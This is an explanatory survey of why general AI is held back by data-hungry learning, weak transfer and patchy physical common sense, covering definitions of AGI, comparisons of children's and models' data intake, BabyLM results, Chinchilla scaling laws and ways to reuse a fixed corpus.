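# Sample efficiency, transfer learning and physical common sense as obstacles to general AI

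## What the three obstacles are and how AI systems learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of mental work a person can do, whereas a chess program or a spam filter does one job. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. People who argue about whether anyone will build such a system, or already has, keep returning to three weaknesses in machine learning. AI systems need a great deal of data, what they learn on one task does not always help on another, and their grasp of how physical objects behave has been patchy.

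Sample efficiency, the usual measure of a learner's need for data, is how little data or practice the learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice, a point Sutskever credits to the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. It can be positive, as when a violinist takes up the viola, or negative, as when a driver used to the right-hand side of the road drifts to the wrong side in Britain. It can also be zero. Sutskever illustrates the problem in AI with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the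 second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He has trained such models, but no experiment supports the analogy.

Physical common sense, or intuitive physics, is the set of everyday expectations that objects persist when out of sight, are solid, and fall when dropped. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests common sense with questions such as "What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete?" GPT-4 (2023) already earned full marks for common sense tested in words, but GPT-5 (2025) scored zero for visual reasoning, which includes working out which flat pattern will not fold into a cube.

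A closely related concept is the world model, a learned or hand-written model that predicts what happens next, often given an action. Someone who can tell by looking at a staircase that a sofa will jam at the turn is using one.

### How a model learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is meaningless at first. In training, a program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with many more batches.

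The loss is a number that measures a model's error, so lower is better. A language model processes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for a probability of one.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, images or video. Sutskever sees its main strengths as the quantity of material and not having to think hard about which material to choose. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks a model must learn a lot about the world to predict text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on narrower examples, such as a few thousand well-answered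 customer queries.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by trial and reward instead of by copying. In Sutskever's account of the simplest version, the model receives a problem and takes perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and that one score becomes the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until it has produced a solution. A value function, which keeps a running estimate of how well things are going, can provide a training signal earlier. For example, a chess player who has just lost a piece can tell that the last move was bad without finishing the game.

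A model's weights do not change when a person uses the finished model, but the model can still pick up a task from its input, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user might paste in three invoices in an odd format and get the fourth one filled in correctly. Training sample efficiency describes how much data a model needs while its weights are being set. This is separate from how much data a trained model needs to pick up something new, so a model that required a great deal of data in training can still learn a new task from a few examples.

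A model can fail under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations it was trained on and those it is used in later. A person who learned to drive in Arizona faces a similar change when driving in snow for the first time. The risk is especially high for a model that has overfitted. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes overfitting as memorising particular features of the training examples instead of learning general principles. An overfitted model does well in development but worse after release.

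In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) ranks generalisation by how much novelty a system can handle. Local generalisation covers new cases of a familiar kind, such as new photographs for a program that tells cats from dogs. Broad generalisation covers situations within one domain that the designers did not foresee. A robot that could enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation covers tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before, and in 2019 Chollet knew of it only in living things.

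### Having skills, or acquiring them efficiently

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. The definition matters here because it determines what kind of obstacle poor sample efficiency is.

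Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". A prior is whatever a learner assumes or knows before it sees the data for a task. If two systems have similar priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Chollet doesn't define intelligence as skill itself because a machine can be skilled without having general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using some general ability that would also help with many other tasks. But with unlimited training data or enough hand-coded knowledge, developers can give a system any level of skill at a task even if it can do nothing else.

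The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now defines AGI more briefly in *ARC-AGI Series* as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The Foundation considers the popular alternative, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, a useful goal but a wrong measure of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller definition that includes breadth, in which AGI can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

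Other definitions are based on breadth of performance. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. They score systems on ten abilities worth 10% each, and GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also list ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They assess what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the company's earlier *Levels of AGI* framework does the same.

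If general AI is defined by breadth, a model that needed a thousand lifetimes of reading is as general as one that needed a single childhood, provided both can do the same tasks. Poor sample efficiency in training is then an obstacle only in practice, if the data run out or cost too much. But the breadth definitions do include the ability to learn while in use. Learning is one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, and a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score is for storing new information over the long term, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

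Whether Chollet's definition makes poor sample efficiency an obstacle depends on what counts as the learner. In his game-playing illustration, the "intelligent system" is the algorithm that trains the network, and the trained network is its frozen product. All the training data then count as experience, so a method that needs a lot of data is unintelligent however well the networks it trains perform. ARC Prize later defined experience more narrowly, as the new, relevant information that an agent gathers about the task in hand. What the agent already knows is prior knowledge, which the Foundation tries to neutralise by building puzzles where book learning should not help. Under this definition the trained model is the learner, and by November 2026 several frontier models had scores of 97 to 100% in ARC Prize's *Results* for its latest test, though the Foundation does not accept a full score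 as proof of AGI. These scores do not take into account how much data the models needed in training.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as general AI. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet, which makes efficient learning part of his definition. Agüera y Arcas thinks the first large language models were already general because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do.

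*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the performance-based definitions, not under the psychometric or skill-acquisition ones. Under the economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that the systems replace labour. A single author chose and scored the definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts may be out of date. Verdicts would still differ between definitions, because the definitions measure different things.

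There is no need to choose a single definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, and says he isn't trying to state the "one true" definition. A definition alone can't settle what inefficient learning prevents. That is an empirical question, and clarifying the word "obstacle" helps to answer it.

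### What "obstacle" can mean

In the strongest sense, an obstacle is the lack of an ability that general AI cannot exist without. ARC Prize's *A North Star for AGI* argues that "true AGI requires more than just scaling up existing AI models" and needs a fundamental shift towards systems that adapt to new situations efficiently. Sutskever holds a similar view. He doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he considers it fundamental that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The claim that AGI needs efficient learning is nearly a tautology for someone who defines AGI as efficient learning. If AGI is defined by breadth instead, the claim is a prediction that one sufficiently broad system trained by today's inefficient methods would disprove.

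A weaker claim is that inefficient learning makes general AI slower or more expensive to reach. Sutskever takes this view of value functions, which would make RL more efficient, though anything done with them could also be done without them, "just more slowly". *ARC-AGI-3* states that today's reasoning models can automate a domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Meeting these conditions costs money, so the paper predicts that companies will start with fields where the data can be assembled and the investment pays off. The generality of AI at any time therefore depends partly on how many skills someone has paid to add.

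People also use "obstacle" to mean unevenness. Hendrycks and colleagues call the profile of current models "jagged", meaning strong where training data are plentiful and weak elsewhere. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same unevenness between individual prompts, where a model answers one correctly, then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Unevenness can become the strongest kind of obstacle if everything else depends on the missing ability. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia and be severely limited.

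*ARC-AGI-3* objects to the word "jagged", arguing that models remain tied to task-specific training, so their strengths and weaknesses follow the training they received. If that is right, much of the unevenness comes from the cost problem. Models are weak where nobody has yet paid for data and checkers, and more spending should close these gaps one by one. This seems to explain well why a model might be excellent at programming and poor at some neglected trade. It is less convincing as an explanation of why a model might succeed on one prompt and fail on a nearly identical one in the same well-covered field, since the training behind both must be much the same.

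### Why the three problems are connected

A learner has to assume something to learn at all. Chollet takes this from the "No Free Lunch" theorem and concludes that the assumptions people are born with allow them to learn quickly, rather than limiting their learning. According to the theory of Core Knowledge in developmental psychology, these assumptions include that objects move as connected wholes, do not pop in and out of existence, and do not act on each other at a distance or pass through one another.

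If a toddler learning to stack cups already expects them to be solid and to stay where they are, the toddler can ignore every possibility in which they merge, vanish or float, and only has to work out how to balance them. A learner without those expectations needs data to rule out the other possibilities. Physical common sense is therefore a prior that reduces the data needed to learn a large class of new tasks. Positive transfer works similarly, since whatever carries over from an old task serves as a prior for the next one. Weakness in either is likely to lead to poor sample efficiency.

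It is less clear how much of the human advantage comes from priors. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have contributed a great deal to vision and movement, and recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his childhood indoors. But people also learn language, mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. This suggests to Sutskever that people have a better way of learning. The inference is weaker for mathematics, because Core Knowledge also includes a sense of small numbers and elementary geometry, which gives children some basis for learning arithmetic. The distinction matters because AI developers could hope to supply missing priors by design or through pretraining, but more pretraining would not address a difference in the method of learning.

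## How much data people and machines learn from

A child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard conversation. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) takes this range from earlier recordings and multiplies it by 12 years to get 24 to 84 million words by the start of adolescence, which it rounds up to 100 million. Among recent open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

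At three quarters of a word per token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens holds 11.25 trillion words, about 112,000 times the 100 million words a person learns from. For the largest corpus, the ratio is about 300,000 to 1. Dividing 15 trillion tokens by 100 million words gives 150,000, but that compares different units.

The ratio also depends on which person is used for comparison. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that a 20-year-old has encountered at most about 400 million words, if they read two or three books a week, and at least 30 million, if they grew up hearing little speech and don't read. A total of 11.25 trillion words is 28,000 times the upper bound and 375,000 times the lower. In the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel assumes 2,000 words heard or read per hour, or about 200 million by adulthood,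 and calls the gap "close to a million fold". A millionfold gap would require a corpus of 200 trillion tokens, near the top of the range Patel gives for frontier models.

These ratios compare intake, not sample efficiency, because a 12-year-old and a language model end up with different skills. The model can discuss tax law in Portuguese, for example. Frank adds that researchers tend to test models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of help. Still, adults pass most of the tests researchers set for language models after reading or hearing a tiny fraction as many words, so Frank expects a gap to remain under fairer testing.

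Games make it easier to compare people and machines at the same skill level. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, or 18.5 years of play at ten minutes per game, and then played against versions of itself. DeepMind did not report the total game time, but the LessWrong post estimates it from the training set-up. Twelve groups of machines ran for 44 days, each generating about 25,000 new game steps a second, and an average step covered 0.369 seconds of play. These figures give a total of 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 13,300 years.

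A person can become competitive in well under a year, but that count excludes the many years they have already spent looking at things, moving about and playing other games.

### Counting the senses

The word count has the same omission, since a child who hears "cup" may be looking at one or holding it. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a child receives. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes per second, by the 16,000 hours a child is awake in the first four years, which gives 1.15 petabytes. Ten trillion tokens of text, at two bytes each, take up 20 terabytes. By these figures, a four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as a language model trained on that text, and a 12-year-old about 170 times as much.

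The LessWrong post revises the estimate in three places:

- **Fibres.** Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits per second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's 10 bytes.
- **Eyes.** Both eyes see much the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20%. A million fibres × 10 bits × 1.2 is 12 million bits per second, and over 200 million waking seconds to age 12 that comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.
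- **Text.** Corpora have grown to 40 trillion tokens. A token is about four characters, and each character carries about one bit once the predictable part is removed, so the corpus holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

Vision then carries about 15 times as much information as the text. With a 15-trillion-token corpus the same sum gives 40 times.

Even 15 may be too high an estimate for vision. The text figure leaves out information a reader could have predicted, but the visual figure leaves out only some of the predictable information. A child who sees the same bedroom wall every morning receives new bits from the retina each time but learns almost nothing from them. The comparison also leaves out the images that many frontier models train on.

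Patel gives a far lower estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, including sensory input, which is still well short of a frontier corpus. Over some 380 million waking seconds, 100 billion tokens is about 260 a second, while the retinal estimate, at four bits per token, implies 3 million a second. Whether the child or the model receives more data therefore depends on how many tokens of text a second of sight counts as, and there is no agreed figure.

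The argument from blind and deafblind people is meant to avoid this problem. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the LessWrong post disputes, replied to the post that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, and more than 99.5% is visual or auditory. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. If the volume of sensory data made people intelligent, removing nearly all of it should do enormous damage. Patel makes the same argument, and adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This addition is weaker because signing is language too, so a deaf child with signing parents is still exposed to language.

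Deafblind people still have touch, movement and social contact. Caroline Rowland's account of language learning in *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, gives some reason to think these matter a great deal. Rowland and colleagues attribute children's advantage to how they learn, not how much information they receive. Children put things in their mouths, crawl towards new toys and point at what interests them, and each action gives them another chance to learn. Frank also lists social interaction among the possible explanations for the gap. Adults simplify their speech for a child and respond to what the child does, whereas a model is pretrained on text that people wrote for other purposes.

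The reply explains how a deafblind child could learn so well, but it largely concedes the point about volume. On Byrnes's percentages, everything except sight and hearing would supply at most about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, a thirteenth of the text corpus. Those percentages are uncertain, because Byrnes recalled them without checking, and the LessWrong post includes a guess that the other senses together might add as much as vision. Neither Byrnes nor Patel cites measurements of how deafblind people perform. The argument makes it hard to believe that the quantity of visual data explains human learning, but it can't show that sensory experience is unimportant, since no child grows up without any.

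### Training models on a child's ration of words

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers test what a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. The Strict track allows 100 million words. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. The first corpus was 56% transcribed or scripted speech, much of it film subtitles. Only 5% came from recorded conversations with children, because fewer than 10 million words of such transcripts exist.

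The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning models in the first round outperformed Llama 2 on the challenge's tests, though Meta had trained Llama 2 on trillions of words. The winners used LTG-BERT, a design that combines several recent improvements to the standard network for filling in missing words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to fill in missing words and to predict the next word.

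*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with stricter rules, which capped total exposure at a billion words, or 100 million for Strict-Small. Entrants could previously train on the corpus as many times as they liked, and more passes had raised scores. The organisers also scored human-likeness, for example by checking whether people read slowly the words to which a model assigns low probability, and whether models and children learn words in a similar order. A new interaction track let a small model learn from a larger model's feedback.

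The table compares the winning entries of 2025 with the organisers' best baselines, which included the previous year's winner. The image track had only one entry. Higher scores are better, and human-likeness scores can be negative because they are based on correlations.

| Track | Language tasks: entry | Language tasks: baseline | Human-likeness: entry | Human-likeness: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
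| Strict (100M words) | 58.4 | 63.0 | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| Strict-Small (10M words) | 58.3 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Images and text | 49.0 | 55.8 | −9.3 | 7.6 |
| Interaction | 54.4 | 54.1 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

No winner trained on 100 million words beat the best baseline. The clearest gain was in human-likeness, by a model that splits its processing among specialised sub-networks and was trained on 10 million words.

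Interaction helped very little. In the winning system, a small model continued a story, a Llama model scored the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity, and the small model learned from the score through reinforcement learning. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining on natural text. This training is a poor test of Rowland's account, though, because scoring a story is very different from following a toddler's gaze, as a parent does.

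Many teams have tried training models on a curriculum, with simple sentences before hard ones, and most found little or no benefit. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes an exception from 2024, in which Suchir Salhan and colleagues changed which kinds of words the model had to guess first, instead of the order of the texts. They trained it to guess missing nouns and verbs, then determiners, conjunctions and adjectives, and it improved in several languages.

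Adding pictures has not helped either. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), no image-and-text entry beat the baselines that year. The rules may partly explain this, since entrants received images already processed by a fixed vision network and could not train their own from scratch.

BabyLM limits entrants to ten passes over their data. Its 2026 round allows image data and teacher feedback in the main tracks and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard was 80.75% on 6 May 2026. The paper's own model scored 85.97% on a separate test of Quebec French. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the organisers also added a hidden test of physical common sense shortly before the deadline.

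### Grammar comes early, knowledge does not

Some of the 2025 models matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP. Models trained on 100 million words can therefore choose the grammatical sentence about as well as models trained on trillions.

The result does not extend to other abilities. On EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge where guessing also earns 50%, the 2025 models stayed close to 50%. They scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. Another team found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as by giving an irrelevant answer. Repetition is a likely reason for the difference. Almost every English sentence contains an example of a verb matching its subject, but a particular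 fact about the world may appear once in 100 million words, or never.

In-context learning also does not emerge robustly from so little data. Charpentier and colleagues found this when they wanted to test the models by putting tasks in their input, and they went back to fine-tuning. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A five-year-old at Frank's lower bound has heard 6 million words and can still learn the rules of a new board game. The two questions about data are therefore linked in practice, because today's models become quick learners only after pretraining on far more words than children need.

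Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, doubt that even the grammar results tell us much about children. Models trained on realistic amounts of data generally remain below human level on grammar tests, and making the text more child-like has mixed effects. The 2024 winner drew about 10% of its text from child-directed speech, and the 2025 Strict-Small winner used none. BLiMP is also easier than the task people face, since they can reject a bad sentence without seeing the good version beside it. Many of the best entries are built to fill in missing words rather than produce sentences. In a separate contest, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), all three track winners were also models that encode text without generating it.

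Bazin and colleagues also object to repeated passes over the same data. A model that reads 100 million words ten times has had a billion words of practice, while a child hears each sentence once. Warstadt and colleagues had defended repetition by arguing that people replay memories. Byrnes points out that a person replaying a memory pays little attention to anything new, so replay replaces fresh data rather than adding to it.

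A study in *Science* suggests that replay matters, at least for a model. Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026), in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, describes how Uri Hasson's group at Princeton trained eight models, each on the speech around one infant during the first thousand days of life. The models started with no knowledge of language and learned to predict the next 20-millisecond piece of sound. They went through the recordings in order and replayed each day's material at the end of that day. After about a simulated year they could recognise the sounds of English, and they then learned several thousand words at almost the same rate as real children. Models without the nightly replay learned words poorly even when they heard plenty of speech, and models that received only part of the recordings learned far fewer words.

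This is good evidence that ordinary household speech is regular enough for a learner to pick out words without built-in linguistic knowledge. But a model trained only on sound can't connect the word "cup" with the object.

### Seeing what a child sees

A 2024 study in *Science* by Vong and colleagues tried to make that connection by training a model on 61 hours of recordings from a camera worn by one young child. The recordings came from SAYCam, a collection of such video from three children. The study used contrastive learning, which rewards a model for giving similar internal codes to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to a frame and words that don't match. The model learned to associate some words with the right objects, but it remained unclear how robust this learning was.

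Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, repeated the exercise with a larger collection, BabyView, which has 863 hours of headcam video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. They first measured how well the speech matched the picture. They used an existing image-and-text model to score the similarity of each utterance to its accompanying frame, then shuffled the pairs and scored them again. The alignment score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of similarities. It is 0 if the real pairs look no better matched than random ones, and 1 if the two sets do not overlap.

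Captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and BabyView 0.012. Adults near an infant mostly talk about things other than what is in front of the infant's face. A second scoring model, built for video, gave higher numbers but still put BabyView far below the instructional videos.

Lin and colleagues then trained two types of model on each of four collections, which had similar numbers of frames and utterances. The test had more than 3,700 trials covering nouns, adjectives and grammar, and used only words from the model's training data. Both types performed near chance after training on the headcam footage, but after training on captioned photographs they came close to the performance of the standard version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on image–text pairs from across the web. Since the collections were roughly equal in size, the difference came from how closely the words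 matched the pictures.

Children learn from loosely matched data, so current training methods seem to miss something that children can use. Lin and colleagues have turned this into a public challenge in which entrants may train only on BabyView. A strong result would suggest that the learning method is the main bottleneck.

The small amount of footage is still a problem for the comparison. At LeCun's rate of 4,000 waking hours a year, 863 hours is about eleven weeks of a child's life, recorded across 31 homes, and the earlier study's 61 hours is less than a week. A model trained on three full years of one child's sight and hearing might do better, but it would still learn from recorded footage and couldn't turn the camera back to whatever the adult was talking about.

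## Why pretraining needs so much data, and how far that can be reduced

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives a model's loss from its size and the amount of data in its training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to more than 400 language models. These had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the usual name for weights) and between 5 and 500 billion tokens of training text. The formula is

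L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the corpus, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence that starts "She ordered the" will go on. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly each of these terms shrinks.

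In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked the constants by fitting the same formula again. They recovered the data for 245 of the runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, and excluded five outliers before fitting.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

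The difference has two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β to 0.28 in their paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting software also stopped before reaching the best values, as they later confirmed. The refit matters in practice because the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit and the original team's two other methods give about 20.

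Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the refitted formula, its loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or 1.974. Only the last two terms can be reduced, the second by adding parameters and the third by adding data. The data term falls slowly. Halving it takes 6.7 times as many tokens, and halving it again takes 44 times the original number.

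The formula describes this pattern but doesn't explain it. One possible explanation, from Eric Michaud, is that a model learns many separate skills, a few useful all the time and most useful only rarely. It learns the common ones first. Each later skill appears less often in text, so the corpus has to grow a lot before it contains enough examples of it.

### What unlimited size would save

A larger model needs less data to reach a given loss, because the parameter term in its loss is smaller, which leaves room for a larger data term. This may explain why humans learn from so little data. Developers with a fixed computing budget have to balance parameters against tokens, but a brain is limited mainly by how much it can experience in a lifetime, so it might make up for scarce data with an enormous network. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that the brain has 100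 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) and that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, models might reach human sample efficiency once they are 10 or 100 times larger.

Patel answers by asking how much data an infinitely large model would save. The calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, meaning one with the lowest loss for its training budget:

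1. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens.
2. The extra parameters shrink the parameter term by α%, and the missing tokens raise the data term by β%. At the best split these changes cancel, so α times the parameter term equals β times the data term.
3. The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term.
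4. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term is zero. The data term can then grow to (1 + β/α) times its old size without changing the loss.
5. The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so the number of tokens can fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

This factor is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the refit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted the formula to runs on a different collection of web text, with α and β both set to 0.353, and its constants also give 7.1. Patel's figure, "a factor of ~10", is slightly high. By the refit, a model 20 times larger, the size difference between Patel's two figures, would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4. An infinitely large model would still need 188 billion tokens to match Chinchilla. That is 141 billion words, or 1,400 times what a 12-year-old has heard.

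Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near this limit. A 12-year-old has heard roughly one token per million synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues set aside the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and some large models among these had losses up to 70% higher than others trained with similar amounts of compute. The reason is unknown. If very large models generally do this badly when data are scarce, making a model larger reduces the data it needs by less than the formula implies.

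Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a related fault. Adding the two terms assumes that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In two large sets of training runs, this assumption caused errors of several percent where model size and data were most out of balance. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

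The power k drops out of Patel's calculation, because two losses are equal whenever the sums in the brackets are equal. But including k changes the fitted exponents. The additive formula implies that unlimited model size would cut the data needed by a factor of about 14 on one set of runs and 8 on the other. The version with k implies factors of about 7.7 and 2.7.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the additive formula still works for its original purpose, dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Its predictions of the loss are less reliable, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that they got worse the further they extrapolated beyond the fitted runs.

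None of these fits comes close to a reduction in data of thousands of times, so Patel is probably right that making current models bigger won't close the gap. The calculation is much weaker evidence about the brain, because it applies to one family of networks trained in one way, and a brain might use its size differently. Byrnes also doubts that size explains the gap, but for other reasons, including that the brain's circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model.

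### Why developers chose to use so much text

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is not optimal for any other goal. Developers also pay each time someone uses a model, and small models are cheaper to run, so they often train a small model on far more text than the ratio suggests. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter.

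Under the refitted formula, a model with 20 billion parameters would need about 16 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla, nearly 12 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Training it would take over three times as much computing, but each use would take less than a third as much. A company that expects billions of uses and can download the text almost for free would choose the smaller model.

Patel's calculation leaves this out because it starts from a compute-optimal model. Replacing the 20-billion-parameter model with one of unlimited size would cut the data needed from 16 trillion tokens to 188 billion, a factor of 86. Today's smaller models therefore need so much data partly because companies chose to make them cheaper to run, and companies could reverse that choice by spending more on each use.

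Text is becoming scarcer relative to computing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3%, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. Researchers have therefore asked how much a model could learn from a fixed corpus if computing were unlimited.

### Getting more out of a fixed corpus

The simplest way to reduce the need for new text is to train on the same text more than once. In experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, up to four passes over a corpus worked almost as well as the same amount of fresh text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

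Kim and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss on text held back from training. With standard settings, too many passes made the loss rise again, because the models had begun to memorise the training text. Using a larger model didn't prevent this, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Weight decay reduces memorisation by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step, so that a weight stays large only if the data keep increasing it. The usual setting is 0.1. The best setting for Kim and colleagues' largest models was about 30 times higher, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew. They extrapolated the curve to infinite model size and got a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model. The standard method would need 2.29 times as much data to reach 3.43, and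 2.09 times as much to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model they actually trained, so the result depends little on the extrapolation.

Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different document order, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One theory is that a single network tends to learn one of several useful clues in the data, while separately trained networks pick up different ones. Consistent with this, the models in the best ensembles were each somewhat overfitted.

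Kim and colleagues estimated that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, which the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match. This estimate is an extrapolation based on other extrapolated results. For the best ensemble they actually built, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the figure was 3.75 times as much data.

Running five models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's output, avoids most of it. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single new model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The student was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even a student the same size as its single teacher outperformed the teacher, provided the original text stayed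 in the mixture.

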